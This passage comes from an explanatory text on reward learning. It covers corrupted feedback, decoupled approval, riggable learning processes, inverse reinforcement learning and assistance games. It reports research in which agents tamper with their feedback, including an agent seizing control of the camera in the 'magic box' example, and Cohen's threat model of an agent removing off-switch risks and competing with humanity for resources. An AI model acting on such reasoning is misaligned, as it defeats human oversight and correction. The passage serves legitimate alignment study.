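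An agent can learn the whole true reward function if every state $s'$ is observable from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. A safe state's report is correct by definition. With more than $2q$ reports, a majority vote gives the right value, because at most $q$ of them can be wrong and all the correct ones agree. If $q$ is 2, five reports include at least three correct ones, but four might split evenly between the true value and a false one.

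Under these conditions the Bayesian agent's regret per step also falls to zero in the long run. The proof has the agent walk at random until it has seen every state from every state that can observe it, which on a five-by-five grid with four moves gives an upper bound of about $2 \times 10^{15}$ steps. A sensible agent would need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

Some sources of information meet the conditions more easily than others. Stories can describe almost any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere, so there may be many observers. A supervisor can assess any situation after the robot has returned to the laboratory, which is a safe state. Demonstrations are also decoupled, but they mostly concern states close to the one the expert is in.

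The vote fails if the errors don't depend on where the agent is. Suppose a supervisor mistakes a flower bed for weeds and approves of trampling it. The robot gets the same wrong answer in every room, so every room counts as corrupt and the vote is unanimously wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that, without a limit on the number of corrupt states, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way. They suggest combining several kinds of evidence, which helps to the extent that they don't share a mistake. Their theorem also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that its actions don't change the corruption function.

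*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies the idea to agents with neural networks. A person gives feedback on single actions, and the agent chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes. Suppose an agent can work or tamper, honest feedback is 0.9 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering changes any feedback given at that moment to 1. A standard agent averages 0.9 for working and 1 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If the agent instead chooses its questions independently and tampers on 20% of steps, the false 1s are equally likely for both actions, and the averages are 0.92 for working and 0.2 for tampering. Working keeps the higher average unless the agent is already tampering at every step.

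### A fact about the world or about the signal

All these methods assume that the agent is trying to learn the true reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that must infer its goal from its observations. They argue that such an agent can't distinguish a message about its goal from what the message refers to. If we send a large reward because we like something about the world, the agent may conclude that we liked the sending of the reward itself.

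Their main example, which Cohen and Hutter retell in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The number is always right. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives as its reward whatever number the camera sees. The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well:

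- Reward is the number on the box.
- Reward is the number the camera sees.

The agent can test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.4 and the paper has a 1 on it, the agent receives 1, which rules out the first hypothesis. No experiment can rule out the second in the same way, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. An agent that wants to maximize reward would then try to control what the camera sees.

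The box is working correctly, so better measurement of the world would not help. Decoupled feedback would not help by itself either, because a report from the kitchen about the shower also arrives through some channel, and the agent can again suppose that its goal is to receive favourable reports. The Bayesian agent of Everitt and colleagues avoids this problem only because they define it as maximizing $\dot{R}$. They don't explain how a designer would give a real agent that aim.

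From here Cohen and colleagues go on to predict a catastrophe. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the prediction:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
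3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming preference for the hypothesis about the box.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. The agent's possible actions are rich enough to include some way of gaining control over its reward for good.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat people in a contest if it is possible to win.

If all six hold, the agent gains by further reducing any risk that something, such as a comet or a person with an off switch, will interrupt its reward. It would end up competing with humanity for energy and other resources.

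Cohen also explains when the assumptions fail. The third fails for a program that plays chess, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis involving planet Earth and a computer simulating the game. The fourth fails for a myopic agent, which counts only its next few rewards, because an experiment uses up too much of the time it cares about. One interviewer suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that if the designers did this by, for example, pressing a button, the agent could keep the camera hypothesis by adding an exception for when somebody presses it. Enough exceptions might make that hypothesis so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate this.

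Even if the agent wants to control its reward, it may not want to take over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the argument that advanced agents will seek power because it is useful for most goals. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but finds that the leading arguments don't establish that agents would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Most of us could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if we could get away with it, because we also care about other people and the law. This objection is good for an agent with several values but weaker for one that, like the agent with the camera, cares only about reward, so its strength depends largely on whether training would produce such an agent.

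Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target*, which the interviewers also put to Cohen, argues that reward is a tool for selecting and adjusting agents, and that nothing about this process makes the resulting agent want reward. One interviewer compared it to breeding from the best-behaved dog in each litter, where the puppies inherit good behaviour without learning that somebody was selecting for it.

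Cohen argued on the podcast Hear This Idea that an agent facing one new video game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and that the agent can interfere with that observation, whatever we call it. He also doubted that an agent could obtain far more reward than any person without trying to. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen argues that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test rival hypotheses about which events lead to reward, since they would otherwise fail at some tasks.

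The CoinRun results support Turner's view for small agents. The actor learned to move right, which is neither "get the coin" nor "get reward". Cohen's answers are about agents that work out what to do in unfamiliar tasks, and the small experiments prove little about those agents. But an agent can use a score as evidence without wanting the score for its own sake. People who play video games for the challenge watch their score closely but don't want to edit it. The argument therefore depends on the agent valuing the observation itself, and the video-game example doesn't show that it would.

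### Learning processes that the agent can influence

In the corrupt reward MDP and the magic-box example, the agent's actions don't change what is really good. They might if an agent learns its reward function from people while already acting on what it has learned. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem through a child who wants career advice. The child will ask only one parent, the mother or the father, and will adopt the career that parent names. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 by a banker's standards, and becoming a doctor brings a reward of 1 by a doctor's standards, so banking is the easier career to do well in.

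Whether this is a sound way to learn depends on what the parents would answer:

| What the child believes about the parents | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Kind of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Changes the outcome if they disagree, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
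| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle which reward function is right, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it. In symbols, the probability of a reward function $R$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations is

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

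where $\mu$ ranges over the possible environments. The agent's actions affect what it believes about $\mu$, but they have no effect on $P(R \mid \mu)$. In the second row of the table, no such $P(R \mid \mu)$ exists. There is a one-in-four chance that the mother would say banker and the father doctor. In that environment a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and one who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, so the environment alone doesn't settle the matter.

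The weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the agent's actions not change the expected reward function. This stops the agent from shifting the average in its favour, but still allows other manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent whose colour is decided by a coin flip and who is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions but not the colours. The probability of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still does better to swap, because it is then rewarded when its opponent's colour wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

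Riggable processes are worse because an agent may accept a loss by every standard it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 2, whichever career it ends up in. A future banker would be better off asking the father (10 rather than 8), and so would a future doctor (1 rather than −1). But the child compares 8 as a banker, from asking the mother, with 1 as a doctor, from asking the father, so it asks the mother.

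Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse holds in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough. They also describe how to use counterfactuals to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, the child could adopt the career that the mother would name if asked. The mother's answer is then a fact about the environment, and asking the father can only provide evidence about it. The child can then no longer choose its own goal, though this doesn't improve the mother's advice.

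### Rewards the agent never observes

Decoupled approval and career advice both assume that somebody supplies feedback. In Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the agent never perceives its reward. It can estimate the reward only by running an experiment, which may take time and do damage. Someone who donates to an overseas charity is in a similar position, since they can't see the people it helps but could find out how those people are doing.

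Some rewards of this kind are impossible to learn. Suppose one action leads to a good state and another to a bad one, but the two states look the same and everything that happens afterwards is the same too. The agent can try both actions forever and still not know which is better. Kosoy therefore attaches reward to what she calls instrumental states, which differ only if some sequence of actions would produce different observations. She proves that for any reward function on these states that meets some mathematical conditions, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began.

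One of the essay's examples is a box of scrap metal that an agent can shape into paperclips by pulling levers. A shutter covers the box's window. The levers don't work while the shutter is open, and opening it makes the machinery inside jerk about and ruin whatever was there. The agent has to look now and then to learn which levers make paperclips, but it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time to end up with any.

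To handle this, Kosoy's algorithm alternates between acting and experimenting. It draws one hypothesis about the environment at random, in proportion to how likely each now seems, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Then it runs the experiment, updates its beliefs and draws again. The essay derives an upper bound on the algorithm's regret, including the reward lost during experiments. The bound holds only if the agent can't make irreversible mistakes and the average length of an experiment is bounded. The agent must also be able to see which state it is in, though it may not know what that state is worth. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold before it knows whether gold is the heavier metal.

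Testing is worthwhile for this agent because its reward depends on the state of the box while the shutter is closed. But the reward is still defined by the result of an experiment, so if the experiment is to open the shutter and look, a convincing picture of paperclips on the inside of the glass would earn as much reward as real paperclips. To prevent this, the designer would have to specify an experiment that distinguishes the picture from the paperclips.

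## Demonstrations: what an expert's behaviour reveals about reward

Kosoy's agent has to run experiments to find out the reward of its situation. If a person already knows this, an agent can learn it from what that person does. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, assuming that the expert pursues that reward. An "expert" here is anyone who knows the goal and is reasonably good at reaching it.

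### Reward functions that make the expert optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an expert who acts optimally. The learner knows the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, and it has either the expert's policy $\pi$ or a set of recorded routes. It looks for a reward function $R$ under which no other action would have been better than the expert's:

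$$Q^{\pi}_R(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q^{\pi}_R(s, a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Here $Q^{\pi}_R(s, a)$ is the expected return, under $R$, of taking action $a$ and then following the expert's policy. For a fixed policy, this return is a weighted sum of rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality. A linear program can therefore search for rewards that satisfy them all.

The inequalities are too easy to satisfy. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, because it makes every policy optimal. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one rules out the zero function but, as the blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, still allows reward functions arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if you multiply a valid reward function by a millionth, the expert's policy is still the only optimal one. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function that separates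 the expert's policy as widely as possible from worse ones. This heuristic gives the learner a definite answer, but nothing in the data shows that the expert has that particular reward.

### Learning about a place the expert avoids

Suppose a person steers the robot from the bottom left square to the charger five times, always by a shortest route, and never crosses the flower bed in the centre. The robot has no reward sample from the flower bed, but it has evidence about the reward there, because the expert could have crossed the flower bed without taking longer and didn't. Demonstrations are a kind of decoupled feedback because each choice is evidence of how the expert compares the action taken with the rejected actions, including everything those would have led to.

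To say how strong this evidence is, the learner needs a behavioural model, which specifies how the expert's reward function leads to actions. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, uses a model called Boltzmann rationality. The expert usually takes good actions, and the worse a mistake would be, the rarer it is:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(s, a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(s, a'))}$$

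$Q^*_R(s, a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the expert is. With the robot's written reward, from the starting square, a move towards the charger has a value of 0.729 and a move into the wall 0.656. The expert makes the good move about twice as often as the bad one if $\beta$ is 10, and about 1,500 times as often if $\beta$ is 100.

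The learner starts with a prior $P(R)$ over reward functions and multiplies it by the probability of each action in the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{i} P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Suppose the learner initially considers two reward functions equally likely: the written one, which ignores flowers, and one that heavily penalises trampling them. Suppose also that $\beta$ is high enough for mistakes to be negligible. An expert who ignores flowers chooses at random between equally good moves. The first move is always safe, but one of the two good second moves enters the flower bed, so half of this expert's routes would cross it. Five routes in a row around the edge are therefore 32 times as likely under the second reward function as under the first, and the probability of a penalty rises from 50% to 97%.

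Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produces a distribution over reward functions, so the learner can measure how uncertain it still is. But Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple settings, such as small grids.

### The maximum-entropy version

Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues developed, is more widely used. Its expert maximizes the expected discounted sum of $r(s_t, a_t) + H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))$, where the entropy $H$ is larger the more evenly the expert spreads its choices over the available actions. The resulting policy has the same form as before but a different value function:

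$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s, a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s, a'))}, \qquad Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s', a'))\Big]$$

A Boltzmann-rational expert plans as if it will act perfectly from the next step on. A maximum-causal-entropy expert instead takes its own later randomness into account, so it places more value on a state that offers several good options. The learner looks for the reward function that maximizes the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, $\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$.

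In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "enters the flower bed" and "reaches the charger". The learner computes the policy for its current weights and compares how often each feature occurs under that policy with how often it occurs in the demonstrations. If the policy enters the flower bed in half its runs and the expert never does, the learner lowers that feature's weight. Training stops when the frequencies match. The learner's policy then earns as much true reward as the expert's, provided the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. As Gleave and Toyer explain, this holds whatever the true weights are, so a learner can imitate the expert well without knowing the expert's reward.

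Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the expert's choices, given what the expert knew at the time. The entropy of whole routes also includes randomness in the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with unpredictable results. Researchers have applied the method to simulated robots by replacing the weighted features with neural networks. A more recent system, GRACE, infers a program from the demonstrations.

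Economists derived the same model from different assumptions. In their version, each action brings the decision-maker a small random bonus that the observer can't see, and the decision-maker chooses the action with the highest total value, including the bonus. John Rust used this version in 1987 to study when to replace bus engines. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a proof that the two models produce identical behaviour if the bonuses follow a suitable distribution. The observer therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether the decision-maker likes variety or has reasons the observer is missing.

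### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Suppose now that the learner has watched for so long that it knows the probability of every action in every state, and that its behavioural model is exactly right. Several reward functions still fit. This is partial identifiability, and one cause of it is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with a potential of 0 for states that end the episode. Then change the reward function as follows:

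$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If state A has a potential of 0, state B has a potential of 10, and the discount factor is 0.9, a move from A to B adds a bonus of $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$. The move back adds $0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$. This loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and cancels the bonus. If a designer added the bonus without the penalty for leaving B, an agent could gain extra reward by moving back and forth between the two states.

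On longer routes, the potentials of the states in between cancel. The return of a route of $n$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_n$ changes by $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, and if the run never ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. Every policy that starts in B therefore loses the same 10, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The probabilities from the Boltzmann formula don't change either, because the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, which cancels in the fraction.

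*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes a second cause, called $S'$-redistribution. If an action can lead to more than one state, only its average reward affects the expert's choice, so the rewards for the separate outcomes can change freely as long as this average stays the same.

Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip. When it moves right from the bottom middle square, it reaches the corner 80% of the time and slides into the flower bed 20% of the time. These two reward functions have the same average:

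| | Reaches the corner | Slides into the flowers | Average if wheels slip 20% of the time | Average if wheels slip 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Alternative | −3 | 7 | −1 | 2 |

An expert steering this robot would behave identically under both reward functions. If the learner settles on the alternative and then applies it to a robot with worn wheels, a risky move looks attractive because it often ends in the flowers. Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large. Wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, then for any average reward you choose, some reward function fits the demonstrations perfectly and gives the action that average.

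This redistribution is possible only if the reward depends on the next state. Kang reports that if the reward depends only on the state and the action, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left under the maximum-entropy model. Magnac and Thesmar proved this for the economists' version in 2002. Such a reward can still mislead in a new environment, because a shaping term written in this form depends on the old environment's transition probabilities.

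A perfect expert's behaviour reveals even less about the reward than a fallible expert's. If the expert never makes a mistake, a penalty of 0.01 for trampling flowers explains its routes as well as a penalty of 100. If it occasionally tramples them by mistake, the frequency of these mistakes reveals the size of the penalty. The reward in states that a perfect expert never enters can also be almost anything, provided that it doesn't make going there worthwhile.

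### Whether the data are good enough for the purpose

Often the remaining ambiguity does no harm. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating both the data and their use as functions of the reward function. Let $f(R)$ be the unlimited data that a source would produce if $R$ were the true reward, and let $g(R)$ be the result that somebody wants to compute from it. The source is sufficient for that use if

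$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

In words, any two reward functions that the data can't distinguish must give the same result.

Let $f$ be the policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert, and let $g$ be the set of best policies in the expert's environment. Reward functions with the same $f$ differ only by potential shaping and redistribution, which don't change which policies are best in that environment, so the demonstrations are enough to determine $g$. They are not enough if $g$ is instead the set of best policies for the robot with worn wheels.

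The same test works for trajectory comparisons, in which a person sees two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. The usual model again involves Boltzmann noise. If the two stretches have returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, the person prefers the second with probability

$$\frac{\exp(\beta G_2)}{\exp(\beta G_1) + \exp(\beta G_2)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a person who prefers one stretch to another 73% of the time values it 1 unit more. If the person compares stretches of every length, including single steps and no steps at all, unlimited answers determine the reward of every step possible in the environment. If the person compares only complete runs from a starting state, the answers again can't distinguish some rewards that differ by potential shaping.

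Here too, answers without noise are less informative, because they show only how the person ranks the outcomes. Suppose a person always prefers outcome C to B and B to A. Values of 0, 1 and 1.5 for A, B and C fit these answers, and so do values of 0, 1 and 3. An even gamble between A and C is worth 0.75 with the first values and 1.5 with the second, so the learner can't tell whether the gamble is better than getting B for certain.

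| Source, with unlimited data | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? | Enough after the transition probabilities change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert who uses every optimal action, observed in all states | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann-rational expert, observed in all states | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes | No |
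| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes | Yes, unless impossible steps become possible |
| Comparisons without noise | At least the scale of the rewards, sometimes everything but their order | Not always | Not always |

The advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the errors following the assumed formula exactly, and on having enough answers to measure each probability. Demonstrations are also easier to collect in some settings. Gleave and Toyer mention car makers that learn from their customers' driving, whereas comparisons require somebody to answer questions.

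Combining two sources helps if each rules out possibilities the other leaves open. Skalse and colleagues find that in a single environment, most sources leave open much the same possibilities. For instance, recordings of an expert playing CoinRun with the coin always at the end would leave open the same two goals as the training rewards did. Skalse and colleagues find that demonstrations from several environments are a more promising addition.

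### Fixing one reward function or preparing for all of them

Adding a fact about the reward can resolve the ambiguity. Economists often choose an anchor action, such as doing nothing, and set its reward to zero in every state. Kang sets out the proof that this is enough to determine the reward. Suppose an expert in some state takes an action 80% of the time and does nothing 20% of the time. Under the maximum-entropy model, the difference between the long-run values of the two actions is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. Behaviour alone doesn't show how much of this difference is immediate reward and how much comes from later states. Once the learner knows the immediate reward of doing nothing in every state, it can work out the value of every state, and from those values every other reward.

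Adversarial IRL, a popular machine-learning method, instead tries to learn the split between immediate reward and later value. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learning agent, while the agent learns to produce transitions that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. According to Kang, the method recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, each action has one certain outcome, the possible moves connect the states suitably and the data cover them, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

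*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns the economists' approach into a procedure, GenPQR, that needs only standard tools:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state. This gives an estimate of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$.
2. Treat $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ as a provisional reward. It already explains the behaviour perfectly, because an agent that receives it and expects nothing from later states acts just as the expert does.
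3. Choose a constraint that picks out one reward function, such as zero reward for the anchor action.
4. Use a series of regressions to estimate $Q(s, a)$, the provisional return from taking action $a$ and then always taking the anchor action.
5. Subtract the anchor's value from that of each action. The difference is the estimated reward.

The constraint can also fix the average reward of all actions in a state, which helps if no single action is a natural anchor. In a simulation with 200 recorded runs and a rarely used anchor, GenPQR's estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with the true rewards, compared with 0.46 for DeepPQR, an earlier method. With 2,500 runs and a common anchor, both methods reached 0.73. The gap was widest with 40 actions, where DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4 and GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. This is because GenPQR's regressions use data from all the actions.

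The anchor's true reward was zero in these simulations. Kang calls the anchor a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can express. That is reasonable for comparing policies in the original environment, where the step-2 reward would work just as well. But if the true reward for doing nothing varies between states, the method returns a reward function that fits the demonstrations and may still mispredict behaviour under new transition probabilities.

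Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole set of reward functions that fit the data, without adding any such fact, and choose the output whose worst-case error across that set is smallest. They also object that a source fails the test of Skalse and colleagues if two possible reward functions give even slightly different results.

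Their example has a road with three lanes and a person, Alice, who values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values and has to estimate how much more reward Alice would get from always steering right than from always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The researchers gave the learner six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons. The reward functions that fit this feedback gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner chose the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that picked any one of these functions could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

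Halving the worst case is a real gain, but the range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback weren't enough to establish even which way of steering Alice preferred. The method's benefit is that it reports this uncertainty, whereas most earlier algorithms return a single reward function without indicating how far off it might be.

### Preferences or mistakes

All these results assume that the behavioural model is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the learner has to infer the model too. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and the planner $p$, which includes the person's biases, turns a reward function into behaviour. The learner sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$.

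Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. For the person who steers around the flowers, the candidates include these:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Fairly sensible, with ordinary human biases | Reach the charger and spare the flowers |
| Ignores reward and follows fixed habits | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else |
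| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| The sensible planner reversed, so that it pursues the opposite of its reward | Avoid the charger and trample the flowers |

A robot that believed the last row would try to trample the flowers for the person, while one that believed the third would treat the person's every mistake as intended. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, since each pair can be extended to cover the new behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a corrupted version of optimal behaviour, which lets them apply the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues. The same bound on worst-case regret therefore holds unless the learner assumes something about the planner.

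The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair. Their argument against this remedy has four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the middle of the table. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
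3. A sensible pair contains more information than the policy, because it has to say how far each action falls short of what the person wanted. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to separate all such effects from genuine preferences.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a couple of extra symbols, so simplicity can't distinguish a sensible pair from its opposite.

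The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to another, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating preferences from biases. The argument also depends on the programming language being reasonable, since somebody could design one in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. But the fourth step doesn't depend on the third and is damaging enough on its own.

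People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. If the learner makes even the weak assumption that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, it can reject both the reversed pair and the reward of zero. It can't reject the third row, because under that row the person gets everything they want.

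Other researchers have tried to supply the missing information about the planner, and Skalse and Abate (2024) review these attempts in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Some researchers build known biases into their model of the planner, such as overvaluing immediate rewards or disliking risk. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate one reduces them. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step, but ran into serious practical difficulties. If the learner uses tasks whose reward it knows for this step, it must also assume that people have the same biases in other tasks.

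No model of human behaviour will ever be exact, so Skalse and Abate ask how much error IRL can tolerate. They extend *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and derive exact conditions under which each standard model still leads to a sound inference. Some errors are harmless, such as using the wrong value of $\beta$, which gives the learner the wrong scale for the rewards but not the wrong best policy. Treating the expert's systematic mistakes as random is worse. To a learner that does this, a driver who misses the same turning every day looks like someone who enjoys the longer route. The learner can also be wrong about which options the expert had. If the expert doesn't know that a shortcut exists, the learner may conclude that they dislike it. Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that errors of this sort can be catastrophic.

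### Assistance games

In the standard IRL setting, the expert acts as if nobody were watching. A person who knows that a robot is learning from them might instead drive up to a flower bed and back away before going around it. This takes extra steps, but the robot learns more from it. The robot could also ask questions, or wait to see what the person does next, if it had a reason to.

An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, gives it one. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ the assistant's. Only the person knows $\theta$, which encodes the goal. The two players' policies together determine the expected return:

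$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The assistant does well only if the goal is reached, so it benefits from finding out what the goal is. Making the person believe that things are going well doesn't help it, which removes one motive for tampering with feedback.

Until recently, researchers had solved such games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a version of Minecraft, where the person builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, following a plan that the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1, and each incorrect one loses 1. There are over $10^{400}$ possible plans, but houses have regular structures, so an assistant can guess much of the plan from a few blocks.

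Standard reinforcement learning failed at this. Early in training the assistant mostly placed blocks wrongly and lost reward, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped a little, but they warn that it could encourage an assistant to obstruct the person and do the work itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. One neural network predicts the plan and the person's next action, and also suggests moves and estimates future reward. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan ahead. The researchers tested the assistants with a simulated person on houses that had not appeared in training:

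| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of standard reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The simulated person is the planner problem again, since an assistant that trains with a poor model of people may misread real ones. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared several models with them. Cross entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better:

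| Model of the person | Cross entropy | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model in the first row approximates Boltzmann rationality, the usual assumption in IRL, and it predicted people's actions worst. It might have done better with more randomness, but it also built far too fast, which suggests that people's departures from optimal play aren't just random. The combined model produced the best assistants overall, and the researchers used it for their final version.

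They then tested that version with real people, each of whom built the same house once for practice and then under four different conditions in random order. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, participants gave the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1, an expert human helper 4.0, and an assistant that had learned by imitating human helpers 1.7. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. The assistant learned from corrections. After it had built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the others in the top row. They did not compare AssistanceZero with the full method that companies use to train chatbots from human ratings, which is hard to apply to single moves in a building game.

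The assistant trained on thousands of houses whose plans the training program had access to, and the test houses came from the same collection, so it had a good prior over goals. The blueprint also fixed each person's goal in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, for instance with a set of hidden tests as the goal of a coding task. The model would then benefit from asking questions and from fixing bugs that the user hadn't noticed. Somebody would still have to write tests that capture what users want, and a model trained on the wrong collection of goals would interpret its users' requests in terms of those goals.

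## GRACE: recovering a reward program from demonstrations

The assistant in the building game did well partly because it started with good guesses about what people build. A large language model can supply guesses about what people want in many other tasks, and it can also write code. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses one for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The method, which came out of Apple in October 2025, returns the reward function as a Python program, whereas most other recent IRL methods return a neural network that people can't read.

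### How the search works

GRACE (Generating Rewards As CodE) starts from two sets of recorded runs. Expert runs come from a person or program that can already do the task, and negative runs come from an agent that acts at random.

1. A language model reads some of the expert runs. It can first pick out the states in which the expert has finished the task, and all other states then count as negative.
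2. The model writes a first set of reward programs. Its prompt asks for high rewards in expert states, low rewards elsewhere, and code that can handle different positions and orientations.
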